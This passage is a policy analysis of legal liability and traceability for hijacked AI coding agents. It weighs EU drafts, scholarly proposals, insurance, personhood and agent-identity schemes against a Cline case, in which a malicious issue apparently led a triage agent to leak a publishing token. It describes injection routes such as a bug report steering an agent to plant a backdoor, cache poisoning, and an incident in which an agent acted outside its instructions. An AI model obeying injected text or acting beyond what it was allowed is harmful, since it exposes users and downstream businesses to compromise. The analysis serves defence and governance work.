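The European Parliament has twice considered making operators liable. Its older proposal, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), contains a rule that fits hijackings unusually well. Parliament adopted the proposal by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, and asked the European Commission for a regulation, but the Commission chose a different approach and the text never became law.

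Article 8 of the draft covered most AI systems. It presumed that the operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise, for example by showing that it had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed updates. But if a third party had interfered with the system "by modifying its functioning or its effects" and was untraceable or had no money, the operator had to pay. A prompt injection changes a program's effects without altering the program, so the wording suggests that even a careful operator would have had to pay for harm caused by an unknown attacker.

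The European Parliament's draft would also have voided any agreement that limited these rights, which would have threatened vendors' liability caps and open-source disclaimers. Unlike the EU's new product liability rules, the draft protected businesses as well as individuals. But it covered financial losses only if they were significant, so a developer who spent an hour removing OpenClaw would probably have recovered nothing.

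Operators of systems on a high-risk list would have faced strict liability and compulsory insurance, but their liability for property damage and financial loss would have been capped at €1 million, shared among everyone harmed by the same operation of a system. If coding agents had been on the list, the payroll firm's customers would have shared at most €1 million. If they had not been listed, national law would have set the amount, so victims of a supposedly less dangerous system could have received more.

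Bertolini's *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, keeps the 2020 draft's strict liability for high-risk systems but drops its limits. He also proposes that victims sue a single operator, the company that controls the system and profits from it. Under the 2020 draft, several companies could be operators at once, including one that runs essential backend services, as an agent vendor does.

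Bertolini would hold one company liable because victims often can't find out which risk caused the harm. He imagines a man with an AI-controlled artificial arm who dies in a car crash. The cause could be his driving, the arm's misreading of a nerve signal, poor maintenance or a missed appointment. Making everyone jointly liable doesn't solve this, because a court must first decide which of them are liable. Under Bertolini's rule, the man's family would know whom to sue. The company's only defence would be an extraordinary outside event (force majeure) or, possibly, the victim's total recklessness. The company could insure itself, include the premium in its prices, and seek reimbursement from whoever was to blame. It could also combine many small claims over one defect into a lawsuit worth bringing.

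A single-operator rule would spare victims of a hijacking from having to separate the vendor's mistakes from the operator's. But Bertolini's study borrows its definition of high risk from the EU's AI Act, which doesn't list general coding agents. He notes that the Act's categories don't measure danger consistently and can treat two similar industrial robots differently. Contracts could also limit the operator's reimbursement. If the rule covered Cline, its users could collect from Cline, but Anthropic's liability cap might then prevent Cline from recovering more than a year's fees. The rule needs to limit such caps, or the whole loss will tend to stay with the operator.

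### Judging the people behind the agent

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that a company could avoid liability by using an AI agent for work that would otherwise need a person. Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew, and an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense. The paper proposes asking whether the people who designed, hosted or used the agent behaved reasonably, so that nobody owes less care because they replaced a human with an AI agent.

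In the Cline case, this rule suggests that Cline should bear the loss, as the comparison with a deceived employee did, and perhaps Anthropic too. The rule would make a bigger difference in the lawsuits over OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, where the claimants may have to prove that OpenAI knew about the intrusion. Ayres and Balkin would instead ask whether OpenAI had controlled its agents reasonably.

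One objection is that reasonable care means little when no one knows how to make a model safe from injected text. A possible reply comes from Ayres and Balkin's discussion of defamation. They think users should currently check what a language model says about real people, but could reasonably rely on it if false statements became rare. By the same logic, an operator could supervise an agent less closely as models become harder to hijack. A claimant would still have to prove carelessness, though, and the economic loss rule would remain.

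Other scholars borrow from agency law and from the economics of principals and agents, which studies how people control those who act for them. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that the usual methods of control work badly on software. Employers can reward, monitor and punish human agents, but an AI agent doesn't need money or fear prison. Training it to value its own money could create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Many failures also come from incompetence rather than disloyalty, and a hijacked agent fits that description well. Kolt therefore wants better records of what agents do, liability for the people responsible for unsafe agents, and agents designed to respect outsiders' interests as well as their users'.

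The most usable rules from this approach concern the operator's own conduct. Gabison and Xian describe two existing grounds for liability: carelessly choosing an agent and carelessly supervising it. Riskier tasks require closer supervision. Gabison and Xian add that if a system is too opaque to explain, a court might infer carelessness from the harm itself, which would bring negligence close to strict liability. That inference would be difficult after a hijacking, because the attack is another possible explanation for the harm.

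It is also unclear who the coding agent's principal is, meaning the party it acts for. According to the review *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Lior would identify the principal by involvement, supervisory power and direct control. Cline chose the task and the tools, while Anthropic built the harness and trained the model, so the test does not identify a single principal.

Desai and Riedl (2025) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that courts should not apply agency law directly to software. They would use it to identify problems for engineers to solve, such as limiting an agent's authority and keeping it loyal to its user. They also warn that the more independence the law attributes to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told a customer supports that warning.

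Desai and Riedl's technical solution is less convincing for hijackings. It relies heavily on authentication, since online services can demand accounts and payment details that make malicious users traceable. But a hijacked agent uses an honest person's account. The npm registry authenticated the malicious Cline release.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also suggests holding each component responsible for what it accepts. The harness is responsible for accepting outside text and passing it on, the model for how it responds, and each tool for allowing access. This works well as a checklist for engineers because it identifies every point where somebody could have stopped the attack. But it goes too far as a rule for compensation because, applied consistently, it would also blame downstream users for accepting the malicious release.

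### A safe harbour for sound practice

A safe harbour protects companies from some liability if they followed specified practices. The idea became prominent in American software policy in March 2023, when the Biden administration's National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed a law making software companies liable for insecure products. The law would have stopped powerful vendors from disclaiming all liability by contract, but given a safe harbour to companies that developed their software securely. The strategy's reasoning was close to Calabresi's in placing responsibility on those most able to prevent harm. It expressly exempted open-source developers whose components end up in commercial products. Congress passed no such law before the administration ended in January 2025.

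Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at Berkeley, offered the most detailed version in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). He proposes a floor, which is a list of well-known flaws, such as default passwords, that would make a company liable however careful its process had been. For other flaws, courts would ask whether the product's design was defective, much as they do for other products. A safe harbour would protect companies that followed recognised secure development practices from liability for flaws that are hard to detect, but not for those on the list.

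The scheme's main advantage is that a small vendor could find out in advance what it had to do, instead of waiting for a jury to decide what was reasonable. Some states already have narrower versions. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies with a recognised security programme a defence to certain data-breach claims, and a 2025 Texas law protects smaller businesses from punitive damages on similar terms.

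The floor would have to change to cover prompt injection. Unlike SQL injection, prompt injection has no known fix, so a ban on the vulnerability would make every coding agent unlawful. Regulators could instead ban dangerous combinations of permissions, such as the one Microsoft advises against, which Cline's triage workflow had.

Critics can fairly say that checklists go out of date and encourage companies to produce paperwork instead of security. Dempsey's floor partly answers this, because paperwork doesn't excuse a listed flaw. Cline would also have struggled to claim the safe harbour, because the US government's main framework for secure software development includes responding to vulnerability reports, and Cline didn't act on Khan's for more than five weeks. The harder objection is that when a company qualifies for protection and an attacker succeeds anyway, the victims bear the loss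 unless somebody has insured it.

### Compulsory and verifiable insurance

Compulsory insurance lets victims be compensated before anyone settles who was to blame. The UK already requires it for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the car's insurer pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act would therefore only partly shield AI providers, although Gabison and Xian cite it as an example of shielding them.

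Coding agents are harder to insure than cars because insurers have few past claims to work from and one flaw can affect thousands of customers at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for expanding the market, says that most of the risk currently falls under policies written for other purposes, which don't price it. It reports that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their customers' AI risk management adequate. Only one in five surveyed businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. A law that required cover before insurers could price it might keep small companies out of the market.

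Insurance can also make policyholders careless. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that it needs to work alongside liability, so that companies still have a reason to check their agents' limits and monitor them in use. Pricing cover from records of what agents do, as *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes, could also help. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives an early commercial example, an insured agent that the voice-AI company ElevenLabs launched in February 2026 after a certification process that included simulated attacks.

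*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to an automatic guarantee. Before selling an agent, the provider makes a specific promise, for instance that the agent will email only people on an approved list. The provider also deposits money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds and pays out funds according to fixed rules. As the agent works, software in the harness logs its actions and sends the user signed fingerprints of the log, so the user can detect any later changes to it.

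A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and pays a deposit. An independent verifier then checks the log against the fingerprints and the promise. If the agent broke the promise, the contract pays the user a fixed amount; otherwise, the provider keeps the deposit. A provider that doesn't produce the log within three days loses automatically. This is better than relying on a provider to hand over a log that could prove the claim against it.

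The researchers tested the system on three collections of agent tasks. It found a violation in 451 (63.6%) of the 709 runs that contained one, and wrongly reported one in 6.7% of the other runs. When the researchers changed two of the test setups to record information such as user approvals in a structured form, detection rose to 79.8% and false alarms to 7.4%.

Results varied widely around the average. In the collection of prompt injections, the system caught 399 of 427 successful attacks (93%), because sending money or data to an unapproved recipient is easy to check. In customer-service tasks, where the rules were more complicated, it caught only 18%, or 60% with better records. AI models also supplied the labels for the other two collections. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 27 of 30 sampled runs in one collection and 24 of 30 in the other.

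The main limitation of Hua and colleagues' system, as coding agents show, is that it can check whether someone approved a command but not what the command did. Cline had given its triage agent permission in advance to run commands, so a promise to run only authorised ones would probably have counted as kept. The token would have been stolen in a later job, and the attacker published the release without using the triage agent. Cline's users also had no part in the agent's session, so they couldn't have filed a claim.

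The fixed payment also gives users an incentive to hijack the agent deliberately, because they can collect it. The researchers accept this because an agent should keep its promises anyway. The payment would work like a reward for finding flaws if the user were a paying customer, but offering it to strangers who can start an agent by opening an issue would be a mistake.

### Legal personhood for agents

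Some scholars would make the agent itself liable. Companies are legal persons that can own property and be sued, and an agent could in principle have the same status, with a fund or insurance policy to pay claims. This would give a victim one obvious defendant even if nobody could tell whether the vendor or the operator was at fault.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. Over two thousand years, the law has given legal status to corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court can question, punish or replace. An AI agent acts by itself, sometimes with no identifiable human in charge.

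If an agent with no money were held liable, its owner could also easily avoid paying. Supporters of legal personhood for agents could answer that the law should require a minimum fund or insurance. But then the insurance would be what protects the victim, and legislators could require it from the operator without creating a new legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) similarly argues that treating an agent's conduct as that of the people behind it achieves the practical effects of personhood without granting the agent any legal status.

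Legislators show little enthusiasm for recognising AI as a legal person. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, discussed the idea in a 2025 paper but did not recommend it.

### The rules applied to Cline

| Rule | Who would probably pay Cline's users | What they would have to prove | Whose behaviour would change |
|---|---|---|---|
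| Strict liability for frontier developers (Weil) | Nobody, unless courts extended it to ordinary losses, and then Anthropic | The model caused the loss | Model developers |
| Operator pays for a missing attacker (European Parliament) | Cline, but only for significant losses | An outsider interfered with the agent and this caused the loss | Operators |
| One strictly liable company (Bertolini) | Nobody, unless coding agents counted as high-risk, and then Cline | The agent caused the loss | The company that controls the agent and profits from it |
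| Objective standards (Ayres and Balkin) | Cline, and perhaps Anthropic | Careless use or design caused the loss | Operators and vendors |
| Careless selection or supervision (Gabison and Xian) | Cline | Poor supervision caused the loss | Operators |
| Floor and safe harbour (Dempsey) | Cline | A listed flaw or defective design caused the loss | Software companies |
| Verifiable insurance (Hua and colleagues) | Nobody | The agent broke a recorded promise | Vendors that choose to take part |
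| Legal personhood | The agent's fund or insurer, if it had one | The agent did something legally wrong | Whoever had to provide the fund |

Most of the proposed rules that would help Cline's users would make Cline pay, which is reasonable because Cline controlled so many of the permissions. But most claims under these rules depend on proof that the token leaked through the agent. The users' easiest claim is still the one about the unrevoked token, which needs no special rule for AI.

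### The case against new rules

Some people think existing law is good enough. An article in Lawfare argues that the threat of ordinary lawsuits can already push frontier developers towards safer practices. Negligence law has adapted to trains, cars and data breaches without a separate code for each. In 2024 the American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, began a project on civil liability for AI. Its guidance won't bind courts, so they can adjust as the technology changes.

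Others fear that even existing liability could do harm if courts apply it more aggressively. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes a "liability wall" that has long protected software developers, because tort law deals mainly with physical harm and software companies use contracts to disclaim liability for everything else. It warns that tort liability could halt the industry's dynamism. Contracts do let businesses price risks they understand. But they offer nothing to people who aren't party to them, and the liability wall protects careless developers as well as careful ones.

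Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that lawsuits are premature while the norms for AI are still developing, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers most. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, replies that blocking state law without replacing it would leave a legal gap. Frazier's concern about small companies is still sound. If compulsory insurance cost at least $50,000 a year, a large vendor would hardly notice, but a start-up with $500,000 in revenue would spend at least a tenth of its revenue on it.

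Bertolini warns that without a common European rule, each member state will develop its own, and companies will have to comply with all of them. But he considered the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since abandoned, worse than no directive at all, because it would have left national fault rules in place and made a better law harder to pass. A new rule is therefore worth having only if it simplifies the existing rules.

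Open-source maintainers have the most to lose from a badly drafted rule. The 2020 European draft defined an operator as anyone who had some control over an AI system's risks and benefited from using it, with no exception for volunteers. A maintainer who let an agent sort bug reports in their spare time could have owed compensation for damage caused by an attacker nobody could find, and the draft would have overridden the project's disclaimer. Bertolini's proposal to use the AI Act's definitions instead would avoid some of this liability, because they exclude people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities. However, maintaining a package used by thousands of businesses might not count as personal.

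## Proposals for tracing an agent to a responsible person

Victims can use a liability rule only if they can find out whose agent did the damage. The maintainer who rejected the malicious pull request in July could not have known that AISI was running the agent behind it. Researchers and governments have proposed several ways to connect an agent to the person or company it works for. Hijacked agents are a difficult case for these proposals because they are also working for the hijacker.

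### Identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, so that others can link an action to the agent's user, its developer and the company that runs it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the idea by proposing an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one session with one user, much as a tail number identifies one aircraft and leads to its maintenance history. The ID has to be this specific because an attacker may hijack one session while thousands of others run normally. Existing user accounts and access tokens identify a user or device, usually within a single service.

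The ID would contain or link to other information, such as safety test results and earlier incidents. If an agent starts other agents, their IDs could point back to the first agent.

Chan and colleagues consider three ways to abuse an ID. Someone could alter a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, invent one and attribute it to a trusted company, or copy a genuine one onto a different agent. Encrypted connections prevent IDs from being altered on the way, and digital signatures expose invented ones. To prevent copying, the issuer has to bind the ID to the original agent's output.

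*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's ID from identity binding, the process that checks who a person is and links that person to the agent. The ID need not reveal the person's name, just as everyone can see a car's number plate but only the registry knows the owner. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and disclose it when, for example, a victim brings a legal claim.

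These schemes need the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a method for agents that carry no ID. An authority places distinctive text, called a canary, where the unknown agent will read it, and the vendor searches its records for the session that received it. In the AISI incident, someone could have put a canary in a reply to the pull request and asked Anthropic to search for it. In tests, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody was trying to evade them, and a version based on meaning survived paraphrasing. But the method needs a vendor that keeps records, so it can't trace a model that someone runs on their own computer.

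### Authenticated delegation, step by step

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for online services to check whom an agent represents and what that person has allowed it to do. The scheme builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons that let people log in to one website with an account from another. If a developer asked an agent to fix a bug in one project, a code host that supports the scheme could check that the agent represents that developer and is allowed to change that project.

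1. The developer logs in to an identity provider, which issues a signed token stating who the developer is.
2. The developer registers the agent with the provider. A second token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. The developer signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two. It might allow the agent to read the project and propose changes until six o'clock that evening.
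4. The agent presents its credentials to the code host, which checks the signatures, the expiry time and whether the requested action is within the limits.
5. The host allows or refuses the action and records the request.

The agent may pass part of the job to another agent. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of the OpenID Connect login standard, would require the service to check the whole chain of permissions, and no participant could pass on more permissions than it had received. An agent that can only propose changes therefore could not authorise another agent to publish a release.

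According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that others can verify. OAuth 2.0 assumes that a person is present to give consent and that permission passes only once. Developers who use it unchanged for agents tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token or give it a broad, permanent key. In either case, the service can't reliably distinguish the agent from the person or from a thief.

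Delegation is most useful against hijacking when ordinary software enforces the limits, as it does with Hardy's capabilities. South and colleagues propose that users describe the limits in plain language, an AI system translate them into formal rules, and the users check the result. They consider plain language too ambiguous to enforce by itself. Formal limits on files and services still hold even if somebody tricks the model. Limits on tasks are much harder to write. A rule can keep an agent out of a billing directory, but it can't easily allow a bug fix and forbid a backdoor in the same file.

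### Records of the agent's work

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. Each entry includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so they have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. Someone with full control of the log could do that. Regularly giving another party a copy of the latest fingerprint, as Hua and colleagues' insurance scheme does, guards against this. The log would still lack anything the harness never recorded, such as the actions of the installation script in Khan's test.

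Signed build records, called attestations, protect users only if someone checks them before installation. Cline's normal releases reportedly carried them, but the npm registry accepted version 2.3.0 without one. Since November 2025, pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages, has offered a setting that refuses a version with weaker evidence of its origin than earlier ones.

The simplest record of an agent's involvement is a label on the commit. Claude Code, for example, has by default added a line naming Claude as a co-author. The line is ordinary text, so a user can switch it off, a hijacked agent can omit it, and an attacker can add it to their own code to blame an agent. Labels help an investigator decide which commits to examine first, but a missing label doesn't prove that a person wrote the code, as Linux's experience with disclosure showed.

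A separate account for the agent would provide better evidence, because the code host would record which commits the agent uploaded, however the agent described them. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends giving agents their own credentials, tied to the user or system that operates them. It warns that an agent running under a developer's account can impersonate the developer. That weakens non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action.

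### What governments have adopted

Singapore has the most complete official guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January by the country's media and technology regulator, advises organisations to make agents' actions traceable through identity management and access controls. It also advises them to divide responsibilities clearly between their own staff and outside vendors, and to require human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. An update in May drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added guidance on agent identity, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026). The framework is not binding, but courts could treat it, like OWASP's advice, as evidence of what a careful company does.

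The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which asked how to log agents' actions in a tamper-proof way, connect those actions to human authorisation and limit the damage from prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the summary of Galluzzo's talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). NIST has since published a summary of the comments and some blog posts, but the project's official page, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments and describes the project as a potential one. In September, NIST finished its guidelines on protecting access tokens (NIST, 2026), which are more relevant to a case like Cline's. None of this work binds private companies.

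The project also won't help an open-source maintainer work out who sent a suspicious pull request, because Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside organisations and initially leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a reasonable place to start, since a company has much more control over its own agents.

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence and notifying the government. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for the AI systems concerned. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary told it to take. An action caused by prompt injection counts as "instructed", so the definition would cover AISI's July incident but not an ordinary hijacking.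 The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. But a company often can't tell which one it has until it investigates, so it should preserve the same evidence in either case.

Binding duties come from legislation, and most of them were not written for coding agents.

| Law | Duty | When it applies | Would it cover a hijacked coding agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Since September 2026 | Probably, if the agent is a commercial product |
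| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products record security-related activity, and users can opt out | From December 2027 | Probably, if the agent is a commercial product |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, kept for at least six months, and reports of serious incidents | Originally August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone most of it to December 2027 | Usually not, because the Act doesn't list general coding agents |
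| EU AI Act, most capable models | Model developers report serious incidents | Since August 2025 | Only if the harm is serious, for example to health or critical infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Since January 2026 | Rarely, because it mainly concerns physical injury and catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar reports within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Rarely, for the same reason |

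The logging duty in the Cyber Resilience Act is the closest thing to a general logging requirement for coding agents. Its opt-out protects users' privacy, but an operator that opts out may later have no proof of a hijacking. Section 1714.46 makes this especially risky in California.

### Testing the schemes on a hijacking

In the payroll example, an attacker's bug report led the firm's agent to add a backdoor. If the firm had used authenticated delegation and a developer had signed a token that let the agent edit the payroll code, the code host would have found every signature valid and accepted the change. The developer's signature would prove that the firm authorised the agent to edit that code, but not that anyone at the firm wanted a backdoor.

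A signed record could hurt an innocent operator if a court mistook permission to edit the code for approval of the malicious edit. The record should also include what the agent read before it acted and where that text came from. The firm could then show that a stranger's bug report came just before the edit, and investigators could rerun the session to test whether the report caused it. Booth and colleagues also suggest tracking the origin of prompts and other data, though to help decide what an agent may do.

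The next table applies the schemes to Cline, again assuming that the npm token leaked through the triage agent.

| Scheme | Probable effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | None | Everyone knew whose agent it was |
| Limited delegation | Less harm, if the limits were broad enough | They had to cover commands and the build cache |
| Short-lived publishing credentials | Less harm | The stolen token would have expired before 17 February |
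| Build records checked at installation | Less harm | Version 2.3.0 had no attestation |
| Tamper-evident agent log | Help afterwards | It could have shown how the agent responded to the issue of 28 January |
| Commit labels | None | The known route did not involve a commit by the agent |

In this case, a delegation token that only repeated the triage workflow's narrow permissions would still have let an attacker use the cache. The delegation rules would also have needed to stop the agent from running an outsider's code or writing to a cache that a job with broader permissions would later use.

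Short-lived credentials would have been more dependable. Cline removed the triage workflow on 9 February, so a token stolen through it was at least a week old when the attacker used it. A credential that lasted an hour would have expired by then. An attacker who knew about the time limit could have published a release immediately, but only while the nightly job was running. Some systems also tie a token to a secret key, so that a copied token doesn't work alone. This would have helped only if the attacker's code could not reach the key.

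A log would have been too late to protect Cline's users, but it might have settled the main factual dispute. Cline could also have had an earlier warning if someone had reviewed the log after Khan's first report on 1 January.

Reporting duties might have helped before the release. If the EU's duty had applied to Cline when Khan passed on the anonymous email about working credentials on 10 February, it might have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours, almost a week before the attack. Whether an unverified email is enough to trigger the duty is debatable. A report might have led someone outside the company to check that Cline had revoked the right token.

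### Privacy, cost and control

Tracing agents to people can expose those who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues mention whistleblowers and the risk that someone will publish a person's private details. Many open-source contributors also use pseudonyms. Selective disclosure could let a contributor with a suitable credential prove that a real person stands behind an agent without revealing who. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes tracing an agent only when there is a reason to, which avoids constant identification. But the intermediary that holds the names and the vendor that holds the session records both become attractive targets, as the theft of old transcripts before the Cursor breach showed. They should keep as little data as they can, remove credentials from what they keep, and disclose it only when they have a legal reason.

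IDs can also help attackers. Chan and colleagues warn that attackers could use a leaked activity log to learn which websites a valuable agent visits, and therefore where to plant an injection. An ID that changes with each session would make this harder.

The burden on volunteers depends mainly on who does the work. A maintainer who reviews patches in the evening can't reasonably run an identity system or store months of logs. A code host can produce build records and give agents separate accounts for every project at once, much as GitHub closed the cache route by changing a default. Mandatory logging should therefore start with vendors and commercial operators. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mostly where agents can have a large effect, and would still let agents without IDs use services. A project could likewise accept patches from unidentified agents but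 bar those agents from merging or publishing.

Signatures make it difficult to invent an identity, but they don't help when someone steals a real one or lends it to an agent. NIST reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, and expects this to continue unless the secure method is also the easy one. More approval requests would only add to approval fatigue. Certificates can also be worthless. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. A 2009 study found that sites with its seal were less trustworthy than sites without one. A victim should therefore treat a credential as evidence of whom to question first, and the account's owner should have a chance to show that someone else used it.

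The last worry is that a few large companies will decide which agents can work online. Chan and colleagues expect digital platforms to be crucial to getting identity binding adopted, and suggest that it could grow out of existing logins such as Google accounts. A company that sells agents, hosts code and issues identities could obstruct rival agents or people who run open models themselves. South and colleagues say verifiable credentials can work without a central provider, but concede that they take extra work to run at scale and that combining them with existing logins may be more practical. Chan and colleagues note that HTTPS, the standard for secure websites, became normal without a central enforcer, although browsers and search engines pushed websites to adopt it. Agent identity could spread the same way if any competent organisation can issue credentials and code hosts have to accept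 those that meet a public standard.
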